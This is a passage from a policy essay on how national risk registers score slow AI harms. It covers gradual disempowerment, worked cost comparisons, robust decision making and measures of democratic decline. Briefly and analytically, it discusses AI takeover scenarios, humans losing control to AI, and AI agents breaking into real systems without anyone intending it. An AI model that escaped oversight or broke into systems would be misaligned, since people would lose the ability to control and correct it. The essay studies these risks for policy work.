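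One historical example is the European railways in 1914. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped to widen the war even though the trains ran as intended. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it made hidden missiles and submarines easier to track, a government might fear losing them and escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

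Competitive pressure can also affect how a technology is built. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The company's new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. A risk assessor would correctly classify this as an accident and might recommend better engineering, but that would do little to relieve the same pressure on the next team.

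The Uber case also shows a weakness in the idea of structural risk. Like most failures, it had technical, personal and commercial causes, and nobody has a good way of deciding when the commercial ones are the main cause. Asking whether any given AI risk has structural causes is more useful than treating structural risks as a third category. The question is still awkward for British officials, whose method is to look for an attacker or a failure.

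### From small harms to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) considers what the many small harms that structural pressure can produce might add up to. She calls the usual picture of AI catastrophe decisive, meaning that an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or permanent decline. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

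She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Forged media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and democracies have adopted mass surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Each disruption might have been manageable alone.

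British officials could score the blackout, but not the fifteen years of decline in public trust and state capacity before it. Because of that decline, a blackout score that was right in 2026 could be far too low by 2040.

Kasirzadeh replies to two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. This is a better argument that harm would spread quickly than that it would be permanent, because Covid-19 spread around the world within months but most economies had recovered within a few years, partly thanks to vaccines that international cooperation helped to produce. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the real world is this complex, and that researchers should monitor critical thresholds and early warning signs.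 That is a reasonable research programme, but she leaves the setting of thresholds to later work, and a warning office would need them before it could start monitoring. Her paper makes a good case that such a catastrophe is possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a trigger such as a blackout. Kulveit and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis in 2025, start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work. Their argument has roughly six steps.

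1. Economies, states and cultures need people. Firms need employees, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread them.
2. This need gives people influence beyond their formal rights. Workers can strike, for instance, and officials can drag their feet over a bad order.
3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in almost all of these roles.
4. Competition pushes firms and governments to use the substitute, because those that refuse fall behind.
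5. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
6. Losses in one area cause losses in others, until people can no longer reverse the process.

People could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and politics without anyone seizing power and without AI systems having that as a goal. In the economy, they would lose their wages and their part in decisions. In culture, AI would produce most of what they read and watch. In politics, a state that no longer relied on their taxes or labour could run efficiently without listening to them.

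The first two steps matter most, and history supports them only partly. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes have a reputation for neglecting their citizens, and some writers on AI expect machine labour to have the same effect. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Oil exports did not improve the Political Instability Task Force's final model, though that is a loose test of neglect, since a stable government can still neglect people.

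Pensioners are a more familiar exception. Most have stopped working, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. But workers' taxes pay for many of their pensions, and no country has yet found out how much influence voters keep when hardly anyone's work is needed.

### Who would let it happen?

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages might disappear but denies that humanity as a whole would lose control. People would still own the capital, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax AI systems' own earnings. It is more likely that a small group of owners and officials would hold most of the power. The post also doubts that this group would lose control to AI. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most important governments, which is few enough to reach an agreement, and they would see the danger coming if their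 AI advisers were truthful. The author guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

Defenders of the hypothesis answer that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. Someone who loses their savings will recover if they can still work, but may not if their work is worthless. They add that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends it. The example also partly counts against them, because British monarchs lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a deposition, all of which people noticed.

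For a national risk assessor, this disagreement matters less than it seems, because both sides describe institutional erosion and differ over who would be left in charge. If a few hundred owners and officials kept control and everyone else lost it, parliament and the courts would still have stopped doing their work.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes how people tend to respond to the argument that AI could gradually disempower humans. Asked about lost jobs, they say the state will redistribute income. Asked why the state would, they point to democratic culture, and asked about culture, they suggest an economic or political remedy. Each answer is reasonable, but all three systems would be losing their dependence on people at the same time. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that one system will stay healthy and rescue the others, but it doesn't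 establish that all three would fail together. Many countries start with a working economy, state and culture, which could also support one another.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the objection that matters most for setting priorities, which is that people can deal with a slow problem as it emerges, when they understand it better and have powerful AI to help. With a sudden takeover, it may be too late by the time anyone sees the danger. Kulveit answers that this AI may serve its makers first, because a company or a government will have built it in a society that weaker AI systems have already changed. The objection also depends on somebody measuring the change.

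Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe a society that hardly resists. They include feedback loops that make things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck in 2023, partly to demand protective rules on AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform worldwide, because the European Union's tradition of job protection and social insurance may soften the shock there.

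This makes the smooth version of the story less likely, but it doesn't make the future safer, since resistance can fail, as the machine-breakers' did. Jedlička also thinks the worst disruption might come from conflict over AI that people expect but don't yet have. He calls this break a social singularity. Oddly, British planners could place riots against automation on their risk matrix but not the changes people were rioting about.

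### What the British entries cover

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* does address some slow harms from AI. Its AI entry focuses on the most capable general-purpose models, and the UK Government warns there that rapid progress may outpace safety measures. Officials mention unfair decisions by biased systems and a possible arms race that would make international agreement harder. They also expect many firms to combine AI with human workers rather than fully automate jobs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call several of these harms structural.

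The entry on dominant technology companies is more useful on dependence. In 2023, two companies held 70–90% of the British cloud computing market. As these firms gain users, their services become more valuable and attract more users, and customers find it difficult to leave. Officials suggest that in the longer term a few companies could threaten to relocate unless governments gave them low taxes and light regulation, "potentially weakening governmental control". This is the closest either entry comes to institutional erosion, and the pressure comes from outside government.

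Neither entry mentions loss of control or the possibility that the state will hand its own decisions to AI. In both, the government regulates AI, funds research on it or suffers from other people's use of it. The government hardly appears as a customer, although a large state could be one of an AI company's biggest customers.

The mitigations reflect the same outlook. For AI, officials list the AI Security Institute, a health service laboratory and a research programme on AI security. For dominant companies, they list new powers for the competition regulator, which are sensible, and the ambition to have a trillion-dollar British technology business by 2035. A domestic giant might be easier to regulate than a foreign one, but ministries that bought everything from it would still depend on it.

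### Eight years in the ministries

An invented example shows what happens when assessors try to score this kind of dependence. In the first year, a benefits ministry buys an AI system that sorts claims and recommends decisions, but officials still make the decisions. Claimants get an answer in two days instead of six weeks, and the share of wrong decisions falls from 8% to 4%. By the third year, the system decides the simple cases and an official signs the decisions.

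Other ministries buy similar systems from the same company or its one serious competitor. By the fifth year, officials also use them to draft policy options and answers to parliamentary questions. The ministries stop replacing caseworkers who leave. After eight years, nobody has broken the law and officials still sign everything, but few could explain a decision without asking the system that made it, and changing supplier would take years.

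Criterion 5.2 of the Dutch method, damage to the democratic constitutional system, at first seems to cover the change. The change affects public administration, and it affects constitutional rights if citizens can't get a real explanation of a decision or a meaningful appeal. It may also affect political representation, if members of parliament question a minister whose answers come from the system they are asking about. Harm to two or three of the criterion's five elements, lasting for years, should receive a high rating.

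But another expert could reasonably say that there is no damage to rate. The offices are open, decisions are faster and more accurate, and the law still provides a right of appeal. One expert might choose "very serious" and the other "not applicable". Unlike experts assessing a flood, who argue about the size of the damage, they would disagree about whether there was any.

Likelihood is just as hard to score, because the rating depends on which part of the process the scenario includes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that ministries hand over the work within eight years and, if they do, a 20% chance of lasting damage to the institutions. The chance of both is 16%, which counts as likely on the Dutch scale. If only a quarter of the damaging cases would become visible within the five-year assessment window, the figure falls to 4%, or somewhat likely. An expert who scored only the handover would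 rate it very likely.

ANV analysts could make the scenario easier to score by adding a hostile state that secretly takes over one of the suppliers. But that would be a different danger, and the obvious remedy would be better security checks on suppliers. The original scenario belongs among the unscored latent threats.

Under the British method, a department has to own the risk. Every department is a customer for AI, and the natural choice, the science department, also published the government's plan for making the most of it. The science department would therefore be scoring the side effects of a policy it was promoting.

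Next, the owner needs an event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows how strong the pressure to name one is. It describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event, yet the event in its pathway is "AI displaces human labour", which is a trend. A British official would probably choose something more concrete, such as a supplier's failure that stops the benefits system for ten days.

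The official could score this outage well enough. Suppose the ministry receives 10,000 claims a day and began with 1,000 caseworkers, each able to decide ten claims a day without AI. If it loses 15% of its caseworkers every year, the same outage will leave more claims undecided each year.

| Years since the start | Caseworkers left | Claims they could decide per day | Undecided claims after a ten-day outage |
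|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 722 | 7,200 | 28,000 |
| 4 | 522 | 5,200 | 48,000 |
| 6 | 377 | 3,800 | 62,000 |
| 8 | 272 | 2,700 | 73,000 |

The length and probability of the outage are the same in every row. An alert assessor would see the backlog growing and recommend that the ministry pay its second supplier to stand by. This would be good advice, and it would reduce the backlog to almost nothing. The risk would then move down the matrix, even though the ministry would be just as unable to do its own work. The scenario measures only whether claimants are paid on time, so it can't show whether anyone at the ministry can still tell a good decision from a bad one.

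Neither method can include benefits, because the best rating on both impact scales is no harm. This matters little for emergencies such as floods, which rarely bring benefits. But at the error rates in the example, the AI saves about 400 people a day from a wrong decision, and a minister would be right to object if the assessment ignored them.

Even if AI halved a ministry's errors, the ministry could still treat one group of citizens unlawfully for years, and the error rate would not show it. Mistakes by hundreds of caseworkers fall fairly randomly, and a claimant may do better with a different official on appeal. When one system misreads a rule, it makes the same mistake for everyone in the same position, and the appeal may go back to the same system.

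### Is it already happening?

The claim that institutions will care less about people as they need them less is still conjecture, as is the claim that the process would become irreversible. Researchers do have figures on several things that should change earlier if the hypothesis is right, but each has a more ordinary explanation.

Governments are using more AI. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Some of the increase may reflect fuller reporting, and a "use" might be as minor as a tool that transcribes meetings. The count also doesn't show whether officials or AI systems make the decisions. How often officials overrule their systems would be more informative, but a falling rate could mean either that officials had stopped checking or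 that the systems had improved.

The British cloud figures show that dependence on a few suppliers is real and measurable. But they cover the whole economy, not only the government, and date from 2023, before most ministries had bought much generative AI. British officials attribute the concentration to economies of scale, high entry costs and the difficulty of switching, all of which would exist without AI. AI could easily make the dependence worse, since the same companies tend to own the most capable models. Market shares can't show whether a supplier has used this position to change what a government decides.

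Trust in information has held up better than many people feared. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 40% of people across the countries surveyed said they trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the previous two years, when AI-generated text and images became common. The steady average could hide an effect of AI, for example if people trusted familiar outlets more and everything else less. Trust in British politics has fallen further, but confidence in Parliament was already dropping in the 1990s, and a lost war, a financial crisis or a scandal over expenses is a more plausible explanation than chatbots.

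Labour's share of income is the figure most relevant to the argument, because it should fall if AI replaces people's work. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put workers' share of business output at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was about 64% in 2000, but most of the decline came before 2015, when AI did very little office work. Economists have blamed the decline on foreign competition, weaker unions, the growing market power of large firms and the way statisticians count the self-employed.

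A faster fall over the next few years, concentrated in occupations whose work AI does well, would be much stronger evidence for the third and fourth steps of the argument. It would not show whether governments would tax the new profits and share them out, which is where Kulveit and his critics disagree.

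## How could sudden and slow harms be compared on one scale?

A minister choosing between building flood defences and repairing the courts needs a common measure, and the simplest is money. In a hypothetical example, Threat A is an acute risk, such as a flood, with a 2% chance each year of causing a €20 billion loss. Threat B is a chronic risk, such as the gradual weakening of the courts, that costs €0.1 billion in the first year and 25% more every year after that.

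A's expected loss is 2% of €20 billion, or €0.4 billion, a year. B's total loss after n years, in billions of euros, is 0.1 × (1.25^n − 1) / 0.25. The table also includes a slower version of B.

| Years counted | A (€ billion) | B growing 25% a year | B growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 34.3 | 5.7 |

Over five years, A costs more than twice as much as B. B overtakes A in year 12, and over twenty years it costs more than four times as much. If B grows by only 10% a year, it doesn't overtake A until year 26. If it grows by about 13% a year, the two threats cost the same over twenty years. The ranking therefore depends on the assessment window and the growth rate.

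The Dutch grid would not show any of this. Over five years, A is likely and very serious, while B is very likely and serious, so both would be in the darkest occupied cells.

Exponential growth also makes it easy to exaggerate B. At 25% a year, B would cost about €600 billion in year 40, which is roughly half of the Dutch economy's annual output and more damage than any court system could do. If B's growth stopped after year 8, its twenty-year total would be €7.7 billion, slightly less than A's. An assessor who ranks B first has to defend an estimate of how long the growth will last as well as how fast it is.

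Expected losses also don't reflect how a finance minister would experience the two threats. There is about a two in three chance that A never happens in twenty years and costs nothing, while B costs money every year. Some governments would reasonably pay extra to avoid one terrible year, and that is a reason to rank A higher than its expected loss alone would suggest.

### What a year's delay costs

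Economists usually give less weight to later losses, partly because money invested today will be worth more by then. This practice, called discounting, gives sudden harms more relative weight, but B still causes the larger twenty-year loss unless the rate is very high. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss in year 20 counts for 57% of its full value. A's twenty-year total falls to €6.1 billion and B's to €22 billion, and B overtakes A in year 12, as it does without discounting. A 10% rate delays this only to year 13. A's twenty-year total would match B's only at a rate of about 25%, which is also B's annual growth rate.

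People disagree about whether a government should discount such harms at all, since a fair trial in 2046 seems worth as much as one today. *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2014) suggests starting with a wide range of ethical views and checking which of them change the ranking. Here, people who favour discount rates of 0%, 3% and 10% can all agree that B is the bigger threat over twenty years, provided they agree about its growth.

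The cost of reversing B, the decline of the courts, matters more. Suppose a government can eliminate either threat for €2 billion today, but can afford only one project this year and the other next year. Flood defences will still cost €2 billion next year, but repairing the courts will cost €2.5 billion because experienced judges and clerks are leaving.

If the government repairs the courts first, it leaves the flood risk in place for another year, at an expected cost of €0.4 billion. If it builds the flood defences first, the courts cause €0.1 billion of harm in the meantime and then cost €0.5 billion more to repair. Repairing the courts first is therefore better by €0.2 billion, even though the flood has the larger expected loss both this year and over the next five years.

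That result holds only if repairs become more expensive quickly. If the price rises by 10%, waiting a year to repair the courts costs €0.3 billion and the flood defences should come first. The two choices are equal at 15%. Some repairs may even get cheaper if powerful AI helps with slow problems, as some people expect. Others may become impossible after a tipping point, which was the Dutch analysts' worry about latent threats. An impossible repair has no price, so an assessor should report that risk separately.

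### Several windows, and a score for speed

The easiest reform is to publish rankings for more than one time period. The World Economic Forum's survey already covers the current year, the next two years and the next ten. In the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), "adverse outcomes of AI" rises from 30th place over two years to 5th over ten, the biggest climb of any risk. Disinformation ranks 5th for 2026, 2nd over two years and 4th over ten, according to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026).

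The two-year list alone would suggest that AI hardly matters. The World Economic Forum says AI may rank low because respondents think harm from it is still distant, or because they count that harm under more current risks, such as war and disinformation. The second explanation would be the same accounting problem as in the British register, where officials record AI's contribution under each danger separately.

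Ranking risks over several time windows shows when their order reverses, but the rankings don't give amounts, so a risk can rise because people are less worried about the others. Ten years may also be too short, since Threat B would still be behind Threat A by then, at €3.3 billion to €4 billion. A minister who sees a different risk at the top of each list still has to decide which one to spend money on reducing.

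Another proposal is to score each danger for its speed and for how easily people could reverse the damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* accounts for speed by treating sudden and gradual loss of control as two of its six risks, and it describes each risk on seven dimensions: intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order. It has no dimension for reversibility, which may be the main difference between a decade of harm and a permanent loss.

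Scores from 1 to 5 would bring back the problems that Cox found in risk matrices, since nobody could say whether a 4 for speed outweighs a 2 for impact. Plain quantities would be more useful. For Threat B, an assessor could report that the yearly cost doubles about every three years, and that a repair costs €2 billion now and will cost about €6 billion in five years. A reader could use those figures in the calculations above.

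### Choosing a plan without a forecast

Often nobody knows the growth rate. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for such situations. Lempert (2021) uses the term deep uncertainty for when the people making a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are or what their actions will lead to. Planners normally predict the future and then choose the best response. In robust decision making, they start with a proposed plan, look for futures in which it fails, then revise the plan and test it again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes using computers to run these tests over a very large number of futures.

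A small version can be worked out by hand. Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend on threats A and B and can't eliminate either. Spending the whole sum on one threat removes 80% of its losses, and spending half on it removes 60%, because the cheapest measures come first. Nobody knows whether B will grow by 0%, 10% or 25% a year.

| B's yearly growth | Losses left if all goes on A (€ billion, 20 years) | If all goes on B | If the government splits the money |
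|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| 25% | 35.9 | 14.9 | 16.9 |

A plan's regret is how much worse it does than the best plan in the same row. Putting everything on A can do up to €21 billion worse, and putting everything on B up to €4.8 billion worse. Splitting the money never does more than about €2 billion worse. A government could therefore agree to split the money without agreeing on how fast B is growing or which threat is bigger.

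The result depends on the assumptions behind it. If half the money removed only 40% of the losses, the split could go wrong by €10.5 billion, and spending everything on B would be the safer plan. Analysts also choose which futures to test, so a plan can look robust because nobody thought of the future in which it would fail. Pandemic planners, for example, had prepared for influenza when COVID-19 arrived.

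RAND uses the method for water resources, energy and coastal protection, where planners can, for example, simulate a reservoir under a thousand patterns of rainfall. There is no comparable model of a court system or a ministry, so analysts would have to work with cruder assumptions like those in the table. The method still suits slow harms better than a matrix does, because it doesn't need a probability for a decline that has already begun.

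### Twenty-six people and ten hazards

None of this explains how to weigh deaths against euros, or either against a year of slow justice. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks, which gives everyone doing the ranking the same information and leaves the weighing to them. The method grew out of American environmental policy. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that it too often considered risks in isolation and reacted to political perceptions of them. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, added that earlier rankings described risks in widely varying ways and that nobody had checked whether the results were reproducible.

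*Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) applied the approach to ten hazards to the United States, describing each with the same 17 attributes, including average deaths per year, the most deaths in one event, economic damage and disruption of government services. In autumn 2012, 26 members of the public ranked the hazards in three workshops.

Participants first read a four-page summary of each hazard and ranked all ten. They then ranked the attributes by importance, and the researchers used their answers to calculate a second ranking of the hazards. Participants considered why the two rankings differed and revised their own. The participants in each workshop then discussed the hazards and agreed on a group ranking. Finally, each participant ranked the hazards individually again and was free to differ from the group.

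People who had studied the evidence for an afternoon ranked pandemic influenza, hurricanes and earthquakes highest. Tornadoes, terrorist nuclear detonations, bombings, chemical accidents and oil spills followed, with anthrax attacks ninth and cyberattacks last. At the time, four of the six main risks in the Department of Homeland Security's strategic review concerned terrorism and only one concerned natural disasters.

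Participants' rankings also became more similar during the workshops. Across the three groups, the average correlation between two participants' rankings, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.15–0.44 at the start to 0.54–0.77 at the end, though in one group the increase could easily have been due to chance. Participants reported learning a lot and feeling free to disagree, but their final rankings were closer to the group's ranking than to their own first ranking, so some of the agreement may have been conformity. The groups did not converge on nuclear terrorism, which one ranked first and another sixth because they disagreed about how likely it was.

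The participants were a small group of paid volunteers, most of whom had answered online advertisements, so their ranking of the hazards is weak evidence of what Americans think. The evidence that ordinary people can do the task is stronger, because earlier studies on other subjects had similar results.

This format is poorly suited to slow harms, because all ten hazards were events and the summaries described the risk over one year. A summary of Threat B in that format would show a €0.1 billion loss, so B would probably rank near the bottom. Also, only 39% of participants said they had considered the delay between exposure and health effects, the lowest share for any attribute. A fairer summary would show B's cost in years 1, 10 and 20 (€0.1 billion, €0.7 billion and €6.9 billion) and the cost of a repair in each of those years.

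The method can handle continuing harms. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the Department of Homeland Security used an adapted version to compare terrorism with other cross-border dangers such as drug smuggling, illegal immigration and invasive species. In another project for the department, RAND included damage to "National Essential Functions", the work the federal government must always be able to do. This comes closer to institutional erosion than anything in the workshops. RAND also planned to report where people disagreed and why, which would be more useful to a minister than an average that hides disagreement.

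### AI beside supervolcanoes

A 2022 law required the US government to assess dangers that could devastate civilisation. The resulting RAND report for the Department of Homeland Security, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), compares AI with five other dangers.

| Danger | Likelihood | Change in risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | about one eruption in 15,000 years | constant |
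| Asteroid or comet | one with global effects in about 10 million years | constant or falling |
| Nuclear war | estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | rising |
| Severe climate change | under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | rising |
| Severe pandemic | natural ones becoming more likely; little evidence on engineered ones | rising |
| AI | deeply uncertain | rising |

The table may explain why Willis and colleagues refused to rank the six dangers by multiplying probability by harm. Geologists can count past eruptions, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. The researchers argued that focusing on probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they asked the same questions about each danger, covering its causes, consequences and timing, the quality of the evidence and what people could do about it.

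The assessment considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society and a loss of human capabilities, such as people's control over their surroundings. A danger that killed relatively few people could therefore still be a catastrophe if it brought government to a halt. The scales for the last three include duration, from months or years up to centuries. The assessment also uses net risk, the risk that remains after subtracting a technology's benefits. This answers one objection to the British and Dutch methods, which can't count the errors that a benefits ministry's AI system prevents.

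Willis and colleagues concluded that AI mainly amplifies other dangers. It could worsen some sudden ones, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and some slower ones, such as the disruption of government and the economy and people's loss of influence over decisions. They rated the evidence on AI as the weakest of the six risks, with little data or rigorous modelling. They cited surveys in which the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, but treated the survey results as a record of opinion.

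Some of this is now out of date. In 2024, the researchers saw no compelling evidence that AI could take over within thirty years. By 2026, AI agents had broken into real systems without anyone intending it, and some serious forecasters expected AI to match the best human researchers in 2027. Neither development shows that a takeover is coming, but reassurance about the next thirty years now needs a much better argument. The assessment is also inconsistent, since one table lists the risk from AI as increasing while the accompanying text says the trend is difficult to judge with any confidence.

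Willis and colleagues listed ways to recover from every danger except AI, because they thought the paths to catastrophe were too uncertain. That seems too pessimistic for the slow harms. A ministry that keeps enough caseworkers to decide claims without AI will recover faster from most kinds of failure, including ones nobody has foreseen. Keeping those caseworkers would also fit the researchers' advice to use a mix of measures, favour those that help against several dangers and adjust them as new information comes in.

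The common questions let a reader compare AI with a supervolcano fairly, but they don't rank the two. A national risk office couldn't copy the scales unchanged, because the lowest step for deaths, "millions or fewer", would cover every scenario in the Dutch assessment. The duration scale is the one worth borrowing.

### Can anyone measure the decline of a democracy?

All these methods work better if someone can estimate how large a slow harm is and how fast it is growing. For institutional erosion, the best-known attempt is V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Every year, V-Dem asks specialists to rate each country's elections, parties and other institutions, typically with five or more ratings per indicator. Its latest data cover 179 countries. Its Liberal Democracy Index combines electoral and liberal aspects of democracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

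According to Democracy Without Borders, the V-Dem report for 2026 counts 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic and 18 that are becoming more democratic. Ten countries are new to the first group, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Less than a year earlier, British officials had left the UK's own institutions out of their analysis of chronic risks. *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* reports that the American score fell by 24% in 2025 and that the country dropped from 20th to 51st place. A fall of that size is hardly slow erosion, and even a warning system that compares each year only with the last would have detected it.

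The ratings rest on expert judgement, and Little and Meng (2023) questioned their reliability in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. Using indicators that need little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, they found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. One possible explanation for the difference is that the experts had become gloomier. Experts who often read that democracy is dying may score a country lower than they would have scored it ten years earlier under the same conditions. A constant bias would not affect the trend, but a growing one could make a country appear to decline when it had not changed.

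Little and Meng also gave an opposing explanation, that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in election results. A government that fills the courts with allies may still win or lose elections at the usual rate, so the objective indicators would not measure that damage.

Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, replied for Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries and has reported a global decline for 17 years. She attributed the disagreement to the choice of indicators, since Freedom House covers civil liberties as well as elections, and denied that alarm in the American media had swayed its analysts. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to combine the two approaches by using observable facts to predict the scores experts would give. They found a milder decline than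 the experts' own ratings show, which seems the most sensible reading for the world as a whole. Little and Meng (2024), answering the replies in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, noted that everyone in the debate agrees democracy is getting worse in at least some countries.

The dispute matters less to a national risk office, which needs the trend in one country, not the average of 179. A guide by Democratic Erosion (2025) recommends using different measures for different questions. Expert ratings and objective data are good for tracking trends over time. Records of particular events, such as a minister defying a judgment, show how erosion and resistance to it happen, but they are hard to add up. For courts, an office could combine an outside panel's ratings, backlog and vacancy figures, and a dated list of judgments that ministries ignored.

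Even with good measurements, ranking the threats takes time. Suppose the true cost of Threat B grows by 13% a year, the rate at which it ties with A over twenty years, and each yearly measurement could be off by up to 5% in either direction. After one year, the measured growth could be anywhere from 2% to 25%, which covers nearly every case in the first table. After five years, the range narrows to between 11% and 15%, but either threat could still rank higher. If the cost of repairing the courts rose by 25% a year, it would triple over those five years.

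## How can a ranking of slow dangers lead to action?

The UK Government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis* on 8 July 2025 alongside its Resilience Action Plan, a programme for preparing the country for emergencies. A year later, the Cabinet Office published a 22-page progress report on the plan. One paragraph of the report covers the 26 chronic risks, without giving an owner, budget or deadline. In a separate paragraph on AI, officials warn of overlapping risks to the economy, jobs and social trust and say that they "continue to explore the challenges".

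The government did more about acute risks that year. A flood taskforce met seven times, and officials assessed 23 emergency capabilities against the worst-case scenarios. The government also took practical steps on some slow dangers. Ministers decided that no more than 60% of the supply of any critical mineral, a raw material for products such as batteries, should come from a single country. After an assessment of collapsing ecosystems, the government commissioned three years of research into indicators and early warning. Officials don't credit the *Chronic Risks Analysis* with either step.

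A high ranking isn't enough to produce action, even for acute risks. The Institute for Government found that, before Covid-19, departments had not planned for economic support or school closures.

The chronic list creates duties mainly through the 2026 rule that the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks feed into them. These owners can do little about the chronic risks themselves. For example, the owner of the heatwave entry can describe how climate change affects heatwaves but can't stop climate change.

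Officials now file the evidence under 87 separate risks. It could still be useful if they grouped it by chronic risk instead, perhaps using the Risk and Insights Navigator, a digital platform the Cabinet Office is introducing for studying how risks interact. They might find, for example, that skills shortages worsen thirty acute risks and plant pests only two. Counting these links would give a crude first ranking of chronic risks at almost no cost. The ranking would favour broad risks over narrow ones, though, and miss any harm that never leads to an emergency.

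### A name and a budget

In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy complained that it could not tell which departments were responsible for which parts of national security. It asked the government to publish a list of the ministers who must deliver each commitment. The science department had declined to send a minister to the committee's final hearing, saying that each department should lead on the technology risks in its own area. That approach is reasonable for protecting hospitals and power stations. But the science department is the natural lead on risks from AI, and if each department handles only the AI risks in its own area, no one is responsible for them as a whole.

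In a reply that the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published in June, the government said it had assigned lead and supporting departments internally, but it did not publish a list of ministers. The committee asked again, and in August the security minister, Dan Jarvis, answered in a letter released by the UK Parliament. He said the Home Secretary was responsible for making Britain a harder target and the Defence Secretary for readiness to fight. Other areas, such as developing capabilities that don't depend on foreign countries, were the responsibility of the whole government.

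Jarvis has a point, because an owner in the wrong department can be little better than no owner. *The threat horizon*, a report from the British policy forum Wilton Park, describes a proposed alliance between universities and the armed forces. It remains underused, possibly because it belongs to the education department and not the defence ministry.

Antimicrobial resistance is a better test of ownership because it is a chronic risk that already has a lead department and numerical targets. The health department's plan included cutting certain drug-resistant infections by 10% between 2018 and 2025, but by 2023 they had risen by about 13%. Ownership did not prevent the failure, but the target made it measurable and MPs could question the department responsible. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, reported on the problem. The department had to answer in HM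 Treasury's *Government response to the Committee of Public Accounts Session 2024-25* (2025), whereas no department has to answer in the same way for falling trust in Parliament.

Making named ministers responsible for slow dangers would not work for long. The joint committee addressed its follow-up questions to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the senior minister at the Cabinet Office. By the time Jarvis replied nine weeks later, that minister had left the post and Britain had a new prime minister. A danger that takes ten years to develop should be assigned to an office, with a senior civil servant who will still remember the baseline after the minister has gone.

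Spending is harder to trace than responsibility. Ministers expect to spend 1.5% of national output on security and resilience by 2027 as part of a NATO commitment, but they told the joint committee that the money would at first cover things the government already does. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told the same inquiry that outsiders can't determine how much of the funding for public resilience is new.

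A separate budget for each chronic risk would make the spending visible but would be easy to undermine. If ministers created a £50 million fund to repair the courts, the finance ministry could cut the courts' ordinary budget by £50 million, leaving total spending unchanged. The risk's owner therefore also needs a say over the ordinary budget, or at least a duty to publish the two budgets together.

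### Thresholds that force a review

The owner of a slow risk can always decide to wait another year. With a threshold agreed in advance, someone has to act or explain why not once a measure passes it.

The Cabinet Office's internal plans for each catastrophic risk include thresholds of this type, which indicate when it should take over the response from the lead department. But the prime minister has discretion over that decision, and the plans aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the country has crossed a threshold.

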